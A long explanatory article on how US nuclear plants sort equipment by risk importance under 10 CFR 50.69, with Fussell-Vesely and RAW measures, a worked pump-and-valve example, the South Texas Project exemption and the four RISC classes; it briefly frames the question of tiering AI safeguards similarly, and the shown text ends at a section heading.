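# Sorting nuclear plant components by safety importance under 10 CFR 50.69, and whether AI safeguards could be tiered the same way

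## Safety classes, risk models and the two importance measures

A nuclear power plant contains thousands of pumps, valves, breakers and cables, and its owner cannot give them all the same care. US regulators have long sorted this equipment into classes and required more testing, documentation and oversight for the higher class. 10 CFR 50.69, a section of the federal reactor rules that took effect in December 2004, gives owners a second way to sort it. An owner who volunteers uses a numerical model of the plant's accident risk to work out how much each item matters, has a panel of experts review the results, and may then drop many of the extra requirements on the items that matter little.

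AI developers face a similar problem. They use layers of safeguards and have to decide how much testing each layer deserves. A safeguard here is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting serious harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. It isn't obvious that the nuclear method would work for AI safeguards. Judging that requires knowing what the method calculates and which older safety classes it corrects.

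### The traditional classes

Under the traditional US scheme, an item is either safety-related or non-safety-related. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), the industry's manual for applying the 2004 rule ("SSC" stands for structures, systems and components), reproduces the legal test. An item is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after a set of specified accidents, to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and hold it safely shut down, or to prevent or limit releases that could expose people off site to serious doses. Plants also use a third phrase, "important to safety", for non-safety-related equipment that carries a few of the extra requirements.

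The regulations call the specified accidents design-basis events, and the scheme depends on which accidents are listed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice issuing the rule, describes the approach as deterministic, meaning that it takes the accident as given. For example, the designer assumes that a pipe breaks and has to show that the safety systems can cope. The approach considers probability only in limited ways. Regulators left rupture of the reactor vessel off the list because they judged it too improbable, and the safety systems have to cope even when one component in them fails, which is why plants install them in duplicate or triplicate. Beyond that, the approach gives little explicit weight to how often a listed accident would happen. Regulators settled on it in the early 1970s or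 before, without data from operating plants. They assumed that the listed accidents could represent the much wider range of accidents a plant might have.

The definition of "safety-related" in 10 CFR 50.2 depends on the term "design-basis event", which the section has never defined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) had to correct the wording of the "safety-related" definition because it conflicted with an older part of the rules. A July 2026 proposal would add definitions of "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" to section 50.2, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The rulemaking timeline compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 29 December 2026 as the date for the final version.

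The safety-related label brings special treatment with it: nuclear-specific requirements that go beyond normal industrial practice. The easiest place to see what these are is the rule itself, since the eCFR's *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the current online text, lists what a plant may shed. The list includes

- the nuclear quality-assurance programme, which covers purchasing as well as design and maintenance;
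- qualification of electrical equipment for the heat, steam and radiation of an accident;
- qualification testing for earthquakes;
- periodic testing, inspection and repair to engineering codes;
- leak tests on certain valves and penetrations in the containment building;
- reports to the regulator when things go wrong.

Special treatment requirements change how much evidence the owner must hold that a pump will do its job, not what the job is. Engineers use the word assurance for this evidence, which includes the testing, documentation, review and monitoring that justify relying on an item. Much of it is indirect, because nobody can fill a working plant's containment with steam and radiation to find out whether a valve motor survives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that many special treatment requirements were developed for this reason, to provide confidence where neither routine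 operation nor a realistic test could. The requirements have a sensible origin, but they are expensive, and they apply equally to every item with the label. A pump that the plant would need in half of all plausible accidents gets the same paperwork as a valve that it would need in one very improbable accident.

### What a risk model adds

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the ways a plant can reach an accident and estimates how often each would happen. The first full PRA for commercial reactors was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of October 1975, which covered two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sponsored the study, says its basic approach is still in use. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator used probabilities only in special areas, such as estimating how often natural hazards strike.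 The major investigations of that accident recommended much wider use, and in 1995 the regulator adopted a policy of using PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed. By the time the industry wrote its 2005 guideline, every US plant had a PRA, and American reactors had accumulated over 2,700 reactor-years of operation from which to estimate failure rates.

The model starts from initiating events, such as a loss of grid power or a leaking pipe, each with an estimated yearly frequency. For each event, the analyst identifies which systems would have to work to keep the core cool, then breaks each system's failure down into basic events, the smallest failures that are assigned probabilities in the model. "Pump X fails to start" is a typical basic event, and "An operator fails to open the valve in time" can be another.

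From this tree of failures, software extracts the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident; take any one member away and the accident does not follow. If a plant has two cooling pumps and either is sufficient, then "the plant needs cooling, pump A fails, pump B fails" is a minimal cut set. "Pump A fails" alone is not enough, and adding "a light bulb fails" would make the set no longer minimal. The frequency of a cut set is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the failures in it. Adding up all the cut sets gives the total, near enough, as long as the numbers are small. (The sum counts twice the rare occasions on which two cut sets happen together.)

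That total is usually the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. A CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ means one such accident in 50,000 years of running one reactor. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant if the containment holds, so analysts also compute the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. A valve that seals the containment may greatly reduce the LERF without affecting the CDF.

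If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But the failures may be linked, for example because the same crew fitted the same wrong seal to both pumps. The risk model therefore includes a separate basic event for common-cause failure, in which several similar components fail together for one shared reason. This event often accounts for most of the chance of losing all the duplicate equipment, as the example below shows.

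Once plants had such models, the old safety labels and the new risk estimates disagreed in both directions. Some safety-related items contributed almost nothing to risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute asks analysts to record why in each case and lists the usual reasons: the item performs no important function, the plant has more redundancy than it needs, or the plant rarely needs the item. The last reason arises because the safety-related list takes each accident as given, so an item that exists for one very rare event counts as much as an item the plant would need next year.

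The opposite error comes from accidents that were not on the list. The deterministic rules require protection against a single failure in the safety systems. But several failures at once can exceed what the plant was designed for, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that such combinations are in some cases more likely than single failures. The standard example is station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency generators. The regulator eventually wrote a separate rule for it with the help of risk studies. The deterministic rules gave no reason to label equipment safety-related because it would save the plant in an unlisted accident, however important it was in the risk model.

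The regulator's 1995 policy tied the use of PRA to support for defense in depth, the practice of keeping several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to harm. The argument is that a model covers only the uncertainty its builders managed to include, and the extra barriers are there for the rest. The 2004 rule therefore keeps the safety-related label and divides both safety-related and non-safety-related components by the newer measure of importance, which yields four classes.

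### From total risk to the importance of one item

The natural way to decide whether to relax a requirement would be to compute the CDF with and without it, but nobody knows the CDF without it. For example, nobody knows how much more often a pump would fail if its maker kept thinner records. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's outside technical advisers, agreed in a letter to the regulator's chairman that decisions are best based on changes in CDF or LERF (*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, 2000). The committee counted special treatment among the important cases where analysts cannot easily calculate the change. The practical substitute is to ask how much the item could matter and set the requirements accordingly.

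Two measures of this are in common use. Let T be the total risk (CDF or LERF), let T0 be what the total would be if the item never failed, and let T1 be what it would be if the item were certain to fail. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of total risk that would vanish if the component never failed:

FV = (T − T0) / T

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which total risk would rise if the component were certain to fail:

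RAW = T1 / T

FV runs from 0 to 1. RAW starts at 1, for an item whose loss doesn't change the risk, and can reach the thousands. Some handbooks instead define FV as the share of total risk from accident sequences that include the item's failure. The two definitions give the same number when the total is built from minimal cut sets, because setting the item's failure probability to zero removes exactly the cut sets that contain its failure.

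The two measures are not independent of each other. Write p for the item's probability of failing when the plant calls on it. Each cut set either contains that failure once or does not contain it, so the total risk is a straight line in p, running from T0 at p = 0 to T1 at p = 1:

T = T0 + p(T1 − T0)

Solving for T1 gives T1 = T0 + (T − T0)/p. Now divide both sides by T. The left side becomes RAW, T0/T is the same thing as 1 − FV, and (T − T0)/T is FV, so

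RAW = 1 − FV + FV/p = 1 + FV(1 − p)/p

Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, derive an equivalent formula that replaces FV with risk reduction worth (T/T0, which carries the same information). They point out that the formula follows from probability theory alone and doesn't depend on the details of any plant's model. They also show that RAW cannot exceed 1/p, because FV cannot exceed 1. For example, an item that fails one time in ten cannot have a RAW above 10.

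### Two pumps and a valve

A hypothetical plant has a total CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year. It has two cooling pumps, which it needs once in 100 years, and either one is enough. Each pump fails on its own with probability 0.01. Both fail together, for a shared reason, with probability 0.0005. The plant also has a valve that matters in only one kind of accident, expected once in 100,000 years. The valve fails once in 1,000 demands. The core melts if both pumps fail when needed, or if the valve does.

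The pumps produce two cut sets. In the first, they fail separately, with a frequency of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1×10⁻⁶ a year. In the second, they fail together from a shared cause, with a frequency of 0.01 × 0.0005 = 5×10⁻⁶ a year. The shared cause is one-twentieth as likely as either pump's own failure, but it contributes five times as much risk as the two separate failures because a single event disables both pumps.

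For one pump's independent failure, FV is 1×10⁻⁶ divided by 2×10⁻⁵, or 0.05. If the pump is certain to fail, the first cut set rises to 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 1×10⁻⁴ a year and the rest of the total does not change, so T1 is 1.19×10⁻⁴. RAW is T1 divided by T, or 5.95. The identity gives the same value, 1 + 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 = 5.95.

The joint failure has an FV of 5×10⁻⁶ / 2×10⁻⁵ = 0.25 and a RAW of 1 + 0.25 × 0.9995/0.0005, or about 500. If both pumps were certain to fail, the core would melt every time they were needed, which is once a century. The valve's cut set has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ a year, so its FV is 0.0005 and its RAW is 1 + 0.0005 × 0.999/0.001, or 1.5.

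| Failure | Demands per year | Failure probability | Contribution to CDF per year | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump, by itself | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | about 6 |
| Both pumps, shared cause | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | about 500 |
| Valve | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1×10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | 1.5 |

Welding this valve shut would raise the plant's total risk by half, which is the most that losing the valve could add. If the one rare accident in which it matters is a design-basis event, the valve is safety-related and gets the same full special treatment as the pumps. Yet under the cut-offs in the industry guideline, the valve would pass both numerical tests for low importance, while the pumps would fail them.

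FV values can't simply be added together, because the same cut set can count toward the FV of more than one component. Pumps A and B each have an FV of 0.05 for independent failure, but this is the same 5 percent of the risk, since both failures are in the same cut set. Making either pump perfectly reliable would eliminate that cut set.

### Why two measures

FV identifies the items that contribute to risk now. It is high when the plant needs an item often, when the item fails often, or both, and it shows an owner where an improvement would be worthwhile. An item that almost never fails has a tiny FV, however severe the consequences of losing it. RAW identifies those items because it assumes the failure has already happened. The item's own failure probability therefore drops out, and RAW measures how well the rest of the plant would manage without the item.

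Suppose the plant has one more valve, needed once in 10,000 years, that fails once in a million demands. Its cut set has a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and its FV is 0.000005, a hundredth of the first valve's. Its RAW is 6, the same as for a single pump. An owner who looked only at FV would put this valve at the bottom of the list and remove its inspections and quality checks, which may well be the reason it fails so rarely. Looking only at RAW could lead the owner to overlook a backup that fails half the time and accounts for 30 percent of the total risk, because its RAW is just 1.3.

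The different uses of the two measures go back to *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), which recommended risk reduction worth for choosing which improvements to make and RAW for choosing where to concentrate reliability assurance and maintenance. Special treatment is reliability assurance, so by that reasoning RAW is the more relevant of the two measures for a plant considering relaxing it. But relaxing it may also make an item fail more often, and FV is the better guide to how much a modest increase in failure probability would raise total risk. If the first pump's failure probability doubled, total risk would rise by about 5 percent, which is the pump's FV.

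RAW can also be miscalculated for very reliable items. A PRA can generate so many cut sets that the software discards the smallest. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline recommends a cut-off for FV calculations 100,000 times smaller than the total, which for the invented plant would be 2×10⁻¹⁰ a year. The second valve's cut set falls below that. If the analyst computes RAW from the remaining cut sets, the valve no longer appears in any of them, and its RAW comes out as 1 when it should be 6. The guideline warns of this error and suggests solving the whole model again with the item removed.

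RAW can also rise when a plant becomes safer. Vrbanić and colleagues consider a system with a single safety feature that fails one time in ten, which gives it a RAW of 10. Adding a backup that fails half the time would halve the risk and leave the original feature's RAW at 10. Making the feature itself twice as reliable would reduce the risk by the same amount but raise its RAW to 20. In the second case, safety depends entirely on one item continuing to perform very well, and Vrbanić and colleagues interpret the higher RAW as a sign of an unbalanced design.

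An item's scores also change when other parts of the plant improve, because both measures are ratios to the plant's total. If the invented plant halved its CDF to 10⁻⁵ through work on other systems, the first valve's FV would double to 0.001 and its RAW would rise from 1.5 to about 2, although the valve itself had not changed. The scores therefore describe an item's importance only in a particular plant at a particular time. A low score is also less reassuring at a dangerous plant than at a safe one, because the same RAW of 1.5 allows a larger absolute increase in accident frequency when the starting frequency is higher.

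The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had further reservations about these measures. They depend heavily on the scope and quality of the PRA, and a model that leaves out fires or refuelling shutdowns will distort the ranking of every item in it. They are also calculated for one item at a time, while a decision to relax requirements may affect a whole group. A hundred valves like the first one, each in a separate cut set, would together account for 5 percent of the invented plant's risk, as much as a pump's independent failure, but no single valve would stand out. The committee also found no firm basis for the lines between high and low importance. Different plants used different cut-offs, some gave more weight to RAW than to FV, and how any of these choices related to CDF or LERF was "unknown".

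By then, some plants had replaced importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, a method based on success paths, the combinations of equipment that are enough to prevent the accident. The committee thought this method might handle defense in depth better. Its main advice was that the expert panel, which makes the final decision, should see the limits of whichever method the plant had chosen, along with the results of alternative methods and of sensitivity studies that vary the model's assumptions.

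## South Texas Project: the first plant to relax requirements by importance

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor station near Bay City, Texas, was the first US plant to drop special treatment requirements based on such rankings. Its operator, STP Nuclear Operating Company (STP), needed more than five years and two approvals to do so.

### Why graded quality assurance was not enough

STP first sought to relax only its quality assurance requirements. In March 1996 it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a programme in which every safety-related item would stay classified as safety-related, but the amount of quality assurance it received would depend on its importance in the plant's PRA. The quality-assurance regulation already allowed this, and the NRC staff approved the programme in November 1997.

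The programme achieved less than STP had hoped because the other special treatment requirements had not changed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of the costs and benefits of the 2004 rule, a replacement for a low-ranked part still had to meet the rules on earthquakes and accident conditions, as well as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure equipment. STP could reduce the quality paperwork for a valve but still faced most of the trouble of buying a nuclear-grade one. In July 1999, it asked for everything it had ranked low to be exempt from the whole group of special treatment regulations, including the quality-assurance regulation itself.

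The NRC granted most of the request on 3 August 2001. In one of a set of notices titled *STP Nuclear Operating Company, et al., South Texas Project* (2001), it refused exemptions from four general design criteria, the broad principles that every reactor design must satisfy. The refusal had little effect on STP because its proposal already complied with those criteria. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given this reason in July, when it recommended the same decision in *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001).

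For low-ranked safety-related items, 15 of the 18 quality-assurance criteria no longer applied, leaving design control, the handling of defective items and corrective action. STP also no longer had to leak-test certain low-ranked containment valves, such as those an inch or less across. It counts each exempted valve as having zero leakage when it compares the containment's total leakage with the legal limit. These terms come from STP's *Risk-Informed Special Treatment Requirements* (2001), the chapter the company drafted for the plant's safety report. A low-ranked valve still had to work after the earthquake the plant was designed to withstand, but STP needed less evidence that it would.

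### How the plant ranked its equipment

STP used four ranks: high, medium, low and non-risk-significant. High and medium items kept their existing requirements. For a component in the PRA, the first ranking step followed a fixed rule.

| Rank from the PRA | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | RAW of 100 or more; or FV of 0.01 or more; or FV of at least 0.005 together with RAW of at least 2 |
| Medium, further evaluation required | FV below 0.005 and RAW from 10 to just under 100 |
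| Medium | FV from 0.005 to just under 0.01 and RAW below 2; or FV below 0.005 and RAW from 2 to just under 10 |
| Low | FV below 0.005 and RAW below 2 |

In the previous section's invented plant, each pump would rank high because its FV is 0.05. The valve with a RAW of 1.5 would rank low. The very reliable valve, with a tiny FV and a RAW of 6, would rank medium and keep its inspections, so the table preserves inspections for important items that would rank low on FV alone.

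Most equipment was not in the PRA, so a panel scored each function that a system performs. The scores also served as a second check on the equipment that was in the PRA. The panel's members covered risk assessment, operations, maintenance, engineering, quality assurance and licensing. For each function, they answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 5 and multiplied each answer by a weight.

| Question about the function | Weight |
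|---|---|
| Does it mitigate accidents or transients? | 5 |
| Do the emergency procedures specifically call for it? | 5 |
| Does losing it directly fail another risk-significant system? | 4 |
| Does losing it matter for safety during shutdown or changes of operating mode? | 3 |
| Does losing it directly start an accident sequence? | 3 |

STP ranked a function as non-risk-significant if its total score was 20 or less out of 100, low if it was up to 40, medium if it was up to 70, and high above that. Because a function could have a low total despite one serious answer, STP added overrides. A weighted score of 25 on any single question made the function high, 15 to 20 made it at least medium, and 9 to 12 made it at least low. For example, a function that is vital for mitigating accidents but irrelevant to the other four questions scores 25 in total, which would be low, but the override raises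 it to high. A function whose loss starts an accident sequence can score at most 15 on that question, so that answer alone cannot raise it above medium.

A component normally took the rank of the most important function it supported. The panel could rank it lower if the plant had other independent ways of performing that function, but never below its rank from the PRA.

The scoring was less exact than it looks because the definitions combined impact with frequency. A 5 meant "high impact and/or occurring frequently", and a 1 meant an insignificant impact "and/or occurring very rarely". A function that the plant needs once in its lifetime, and whose loss would then probably melt the core, fits both descriptions. The same conflict between frequency and consequence causes FV and RAW to give conflicting results. The panel had to settle it by what STP called collective judgment and experience.

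Even so, outside reviewers liked the structure. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 488th Meeting* (2001) records that the committee's chairman, George Apostolakis, counted it in the application's favour at the December 2001 meeting. Timothy Reed of the NRC staff had watched panels at other plants try out the planned national method. He found that they worked through FV and RAW well but needed more structure when considering non-numerical factors. William Shack, another committee member, pointed out a gap in the South Texas questions, which all aimed at preventing core damage and early release. A filter system that limits smaller releases affects neither CDF nor LERF, but its purpose is to keep off-site doses within the legal limits. The staff answered that a panel should identify such a system when it considers defense in depth.

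The national method that followed sorts components into two categories, while South Texas used four. It divides them at an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2, the same values below which South Texas ranked a component low. The larger differences are in the assessments that analysts carry out. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2006), a guide from the US power industry's research institute, describes separate assessments for internal failures, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown, followed by a separate check on defense in depth before the panel meets. South Texas had one PRA for operation at full power, covering internal and external events, and left shutdown largely to the panel. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had warned that the South Texas application might not be an adequate template for other plants, because so much depended on the particular plant.

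### Where the equipment ended up

STP sorted everything in 29 systems. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the two units had about 44,000 items in their safety systems, and the PRA importance measures ranked only about 2,400 of them, or roughly 6 percent. The panel ranked the other 94 percent or so by expert judgment, although the method is usually described in terms of FV and RAW. The panel could rank so many items partly because STP let it write general notes, each justifying one rank for a whole family of similar components.

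EPRI gives the results as percentages.

| South Texas equipment | Safety-related items ranked significant | Non-safety-related items ranked significant |
|---|---|---|
| All sorted equipment | 24% | 1% |
| Reactor coolant system | 66% | 14% |
| Residual heat removal system | 36% | 20% |
| Auxiliary feedwater system | 32% | 6% |

Overall, 76 percent of safety-related items ranked low. The exact number of components is unclear, because the committee's letter describes the 44,000 items both as safety-related and as part of safety systems, which also contain equipment that is not safety-related.

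However, 372 items without the safety-related label ranked high or medium in importance. The committee understood that STP would upgrade these to safety-related as far as possible, and called that an improvement in safety. But under STP's draft, the items would stay non-safety-related. The company would evaluate each one and, if existing controls were not enough, add controls aimed at the features that made it important.

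EPRI also compared South Texas with two plants that were testing the national method. In the system that tops up and purifies the reactor's cooling water, the share of safety-related items ranked significant ranged from 8 to 22 percent across South Texas and Surry, in Virginia. In the containment sprays, it ranged from 0 to 2 percent across South Texas and Wolf Creek, in Kansas. EPRI took the similarity as a sign that the panels' rankings were valid. That overstates the similarity, since the highest share in the first system was nearly three times the lowest. Even close agreement would show only that the panels reasoned alike, because they could all have overlooked the same risks.

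### How much treatment a low-ranked item still needed

The hardest argument in the review was over treatment. In their draft evaluation of November 2000, the NRC staff were considering a finding that they themselves were confident low-ranked safety-related items would work in a design-basis accident. To make that finding, they needed to know how STP would buy, install, maintain and test the items, and they had already identified several proposed methods they considered inadequate. STP complained that the staff had promised to look at what its programmes would accomplish but kept asking how it would run them.

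By April 2001 the staff had given up on that finding. NRC's *Summary of April 4-5, 2001, Meeting with STP Nuclear Operating Company* (2001) records that the staff would assess only whether the elements of STP's programme could keep the items functional if STP carried out the programme effectively. They would not conclude that the items would work, and would "rely heavily on the engineering judgment of the licensee". The staff reasoned that, because they had accepted the items' low importance ranking, they did not need to review the details of how STP would treat them.

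This put far more weight on the ranking, which helps to explain another dispute at the same meeting. STP wanted to take the panel's questions, weights and score bands out of the safety report, where they would be binding. The staff refused because every exemption now depended on the sorting process. Under STP's draft change rules, it could alter the sorting process without asking first, unless the change would make the process worse at identifying high and medium items. It could also alter how it treated equipment, unless the change would reduce confidence that the equipment worked. It would have to report any such change within 60 days.

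In April the two sides still disagreed about earthquakes, accident conditions and the testing of pumps and valves. STP's draft of 1 May shows roughly the terms they were moving toward. Under the draft, a replacement part had to suit the earthquake and accident conditions in the plant's design, but STP could establish this from the vendor's documents, a comparison with the old part, engineering analysis, or a test without the margins that nuclear rules require. STP could also depart from a vendor's maintenance advice for a technical reason without writing the reason down, so an inspector who later doubted the decision would have little to examine except whether the equipment still worked.

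STP feared that inspectors would use all the detail in the safety report against it. The staff replied that problems with low-ranked items would probably never be serious enough to bring heightened oversight, unless the plant repeatedly failed to correct them. At the commissioners' briefing on 20 July 2001, *South Texas Project Presentation to the NRC Commissioners* (Sheppard, 2001) described the review as "an extensive, evolving process". Others in the industry thought STP had conceded too much, and another set of slides at the briefing outlined less prescriptive requirements for low-ranked equipment than STP had accepted.

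The disagreement continued after the exemption. At the December 2001 meeting on the draft national rule, the committee's vice chairman, Mario Bonaca, brought up motor-operated valves. Some had failed to work under accident conditions because their stems were too weak or their grease had hardened, and the industry had learned to test them under those conditions. The tests would no longer be mandatory for low-ranked valves, and Bonaca could not see what "functional" would mean without them. Stephen Rosen, a member who had been involved in the South Texas programme, answered that the first question was whether it mattered if the valve worked, and that for these valves it mattered very little. He added that plants would still test them, but less often or less severely.

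Rosen's reply is good for a single valve, but hardened grease is a common-cause failure that could disable many low-ranked valves at once.

### Failure rates, savings and second thoughts

STP looked at the low-ranked equipment as a group. The company could not calculate the effect of dropping special treatment, so it raised the failure rates of the low-ranked components in its PRA tenfold and found that CDF and LERF rose by acceptably small amounts. At the staff's request, it also looked at late containment failures and found a similar result.

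To defend the factor of ten, STP compared safety-related and non-safety-related components in three industry databases. Components with ordinary commercial treatment and those with special treatment had failed at equivalent rates. This is evidence that the extra requirements do little to improve reliability in daily service. It is much weaker evidence about how components perform in accidents because, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted, all the data came from normal operation.

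The comparison also dates from before the exemption, and no before-and-after study of South Texas's own low-ranked equipment appears to be public. The plant should have the data for one, since it committed to compiling performance data for every sorted system at least once per operating cycle. The study would have had to cover many years, because STP said it would not replace existing low-ranked parts without good cause, such as failure or obsolescence. For years after 2001, much of the equipment under commercial treatment would therefore still have been bought to nuclear standards.

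The savings are no better documented. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the review took more than 14,000 hours of NRC staff time. It also quoted James Sheppard, the STP vice president who had briefed the commissioners, who expected "significant savings" once the plant had carefully introduced the change over two years. His forecast included no figure, and there seems to be no published account of what the exemption saved.

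Rosen told the December meeting that a few South Texas components had later moved up in rank, and that a couple of these cases were "particularly nasty". The plant had to review everything it had done to those components since first ranking them low, and correct it. He was speaking only four months after the exemption, so the relaxed work probably dated from the graded quality assurance programme. He could not remember why the ranks had changed, but he explained that the plant updates its PRA every few years with new failure data, which can raise a RAW from 1.9 to 2.1. He advised showing the panel how uncertain each number is and putting any item that falls just below the threshold in the higher category from the start.

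## The 2004 rule: four classes and what each must meet

The exemption South Texas obtained applied only to that station, so other owners would have had to argue the same case again. When the NRC granted it in August 2001, the agency had been working for more than two years on a rule that any plant could use.

### From "Option 2" to a new section

In December 1998 the NRC staff sent a paper, SECY-98-300, to the commissioners, who head the agency and vote on its rules. It gave options for using risk estimates in the reactor regulations. Option 2 was to change which equipment needs special treatment, and Option 3 was to reconsider the technical requirements themselves, including the list of design-basis accidents. In June 1999 the commissioners told the staff to go ahead with Option 2, and the 2004 rule stays within that option. An owner who finds that a valve matters little to safety may keep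 less detailed records on it but may not use the rule to remove it.

In October 1999, the staff's rulemaking plan, SECY-99-256, proposed adding a new section to the reactor rules. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* compares that choice with three alternatives. Exempting plants one at a time would probably have been more efficient if only a few owners were interested, but the NRC expected interest from more than a few. Adding a new term such as "safety-significant" would have required amending every special treatment rule, and the term alone would not have ensured that the demoted equipment still worked. Redefining "safety-related" would have avoided those amendments, but the term would then have had two meanings at any plant that sorted only some of its systems.

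The NRC had also planned to put detailed sorting requirements in an Appendix T. It dropped the appendix after commenters objected in 2000, and kept shorter requirements in the rule, supported by a regulatory guide. (The Appendix T that the NRC proposed in July 2026 is a separate document on quality assurance.) The NRC published the proposed rule on 16 May 2003 and received 26 sets of comments. The commissioners approved a revised version in October 2004, and the NRC published it on 22 November.

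### The four classes

| Class | Safety-related? | Safety significance | Special treatment | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | High | All of it stays | Treatment that supports the performance assumed in the sorting; monitoring; event reports |
| RISC-2 | No | High | Whatever applied before stays | The same as for RISC-1 |
| RISC-3 | Yes | Low | Most of it goes | "Reasonable confidence" that the item still works; inspection, testing and corrective action |
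| RISC-4 | No | Low | Any listed requirement that applied goes | No new treatment requirements |

An item ranks high if it performs at least one "safety significant function", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines as a function whose loss or degradation could significantly worsen defense in depth, safety margin or risk. Safety margin is the gap between what equipment can withstand and the conditions it would face in an accident. Because risk is only one of the three grounds, a low FV and a low RAW are not enough to put an item in a low class.

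### Who may apply, and what the NRC approves

The rule is open to anyone licensed to run a light-water reactor, the type every US commercial plant uses, and to applicants for new reactors of that type. The owner of an existing plant must request a licence amendment. In the request, the owner describes the sorting process, explains why the PRA and any other risk studies are good enough for it, and reports what outside reviewers of the PRA found. The owner must also explain how it will show that relaxing treatment raises risk only slightly, accounting for common-cause failure and known ways equipment degrades.

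The PRA need only cover accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor runs at full power. The owner must also consider fires, earthquakes and shutdown, but may use simpler methods for them. State commenters and public interest groups wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require and review a PRA covering all these conditions. The NRC refused, saying its guidance makes the simpler methods more likely to put items in the high classes. An owner who models less of the plant's risk should therefore have fewer items whose requirements can be relaxed, which is a reason to extend the model.

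The NRC approves the sorting process once. The owner can then apply it to any system in the plant without further approval, as long as the owner stays within what the NRC reviewed. One commenter objected even to this single approval, arguing that requiring a licence amendment would discourage owners and that routine inspections could check compliance. The Commission replied that its reviewers would need "substantial engineering judgment", because the rule contains no objective criteria for an adequate PRA, which is where the sorting starts.

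For a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year or less, the Commission counts an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ a year as "small". This limit applies to the total increase from everything the plant ever sorts, even if it does the sorting in stages. The invented plant in the first section has a CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, which could rise by half and remain within the limit.

### What a RISC-3 item leaves behind

The list of requirements that an owner may drop mixes whole regulations with fragments of others.

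| Provision | What the owner no longer has to do | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21 and § 50.55(e) | Report serious defects in supplied parts to the NRC, at operating plants and plants under construction respectively | Correct the defect |
| § 50.49 | Qualify electrical equipment for accident heat, steam and radiation by the prescribed methods | Use equipment designed for those conditions |
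| § 50.55a(f) | Test pumps and valves to an engineering code | Test by some adequate method |
| § 50.55a(g), for second- and third-tier pressure equipment | Follow the code for inspections, repairs and replacements | Use replacement material that resists fracture |
| § 50.55a(h), in part | Meet specified quality and qualification standards for electrical parts of protection systems | Meet the rest of those standards |
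| § 50.65, except paragraph (a)(4) | Monitor the effectiveness of maintenance under the NRC's maintenance rule | Assess the risk before starting maintenance |
| §§ 50.72 and 50.73 | Report failures and other events to the NRC | Find and correct the failures |
| Appendix B, and the part of § 50.46a(b) that applies it to gas vents on the cooling circuit | Run the nuclear quality-assurance programme | Find the cause of significant problems and prevent a repeat |
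| Appendix J, in part | Leak-test certain containment penetrations and valves | Leak-test the others |
| Part 100, Appendix A, in part | Prove earthquake resistance by qualification tests and prescribed methods | Use equipment that can withstand the earthquake |

A low-ranked containment valve is exempt from leak tests only if it is also an inch or less across or meets one of three other conditions, which concern its job in an accident or the piping around it. One of these is that the valve normally stays closed in a sealed, water-filled system. The Commission considers the containment essential to defense in depth against both early and late releases of radioactivity. An owner who moves supporting equipment into RISC-3 must show that the containment still works as a barrier without significant degradation.

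The rule drops all 18 quality-assurance criteria for RISC-3 items, including the three that South Texas had kept. A brief corrective-action requirement replaces one of those three, but the new treatment requirements have no equivalent for design control. The Commission relied instead on § 50.59, the existing rule on when an owner may change a plant without prior approval.

Ending defect reporting for RISC-3 parts also affects other plants. Part 21 requires owners and suppliers to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) promptly about a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, so that other plants with the same part can check theirs. The NRC decided that a single RISC-3 failure could not create such a hazard. That would take simultaneous failures in several systems, which the NRC held the remaining requirements would prevent if owners carried them out effectively. It also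 doubted that one plant's report on a RISC-3 part would help others much, since each plant may now treat such parts in its own way.

This argument is weaker than the rest of the rule, because a bad batch of parts could cause failures in several systems at once. Some reports will probably continue, because suppliers that sold a part as safety-related still have a contractual duty to report and won't know that the buyer has reclassified it. The Commission considered making owners tell them but decided against it, partly because the reports might still reveal problems at other facilities.

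### Reasonable confidence

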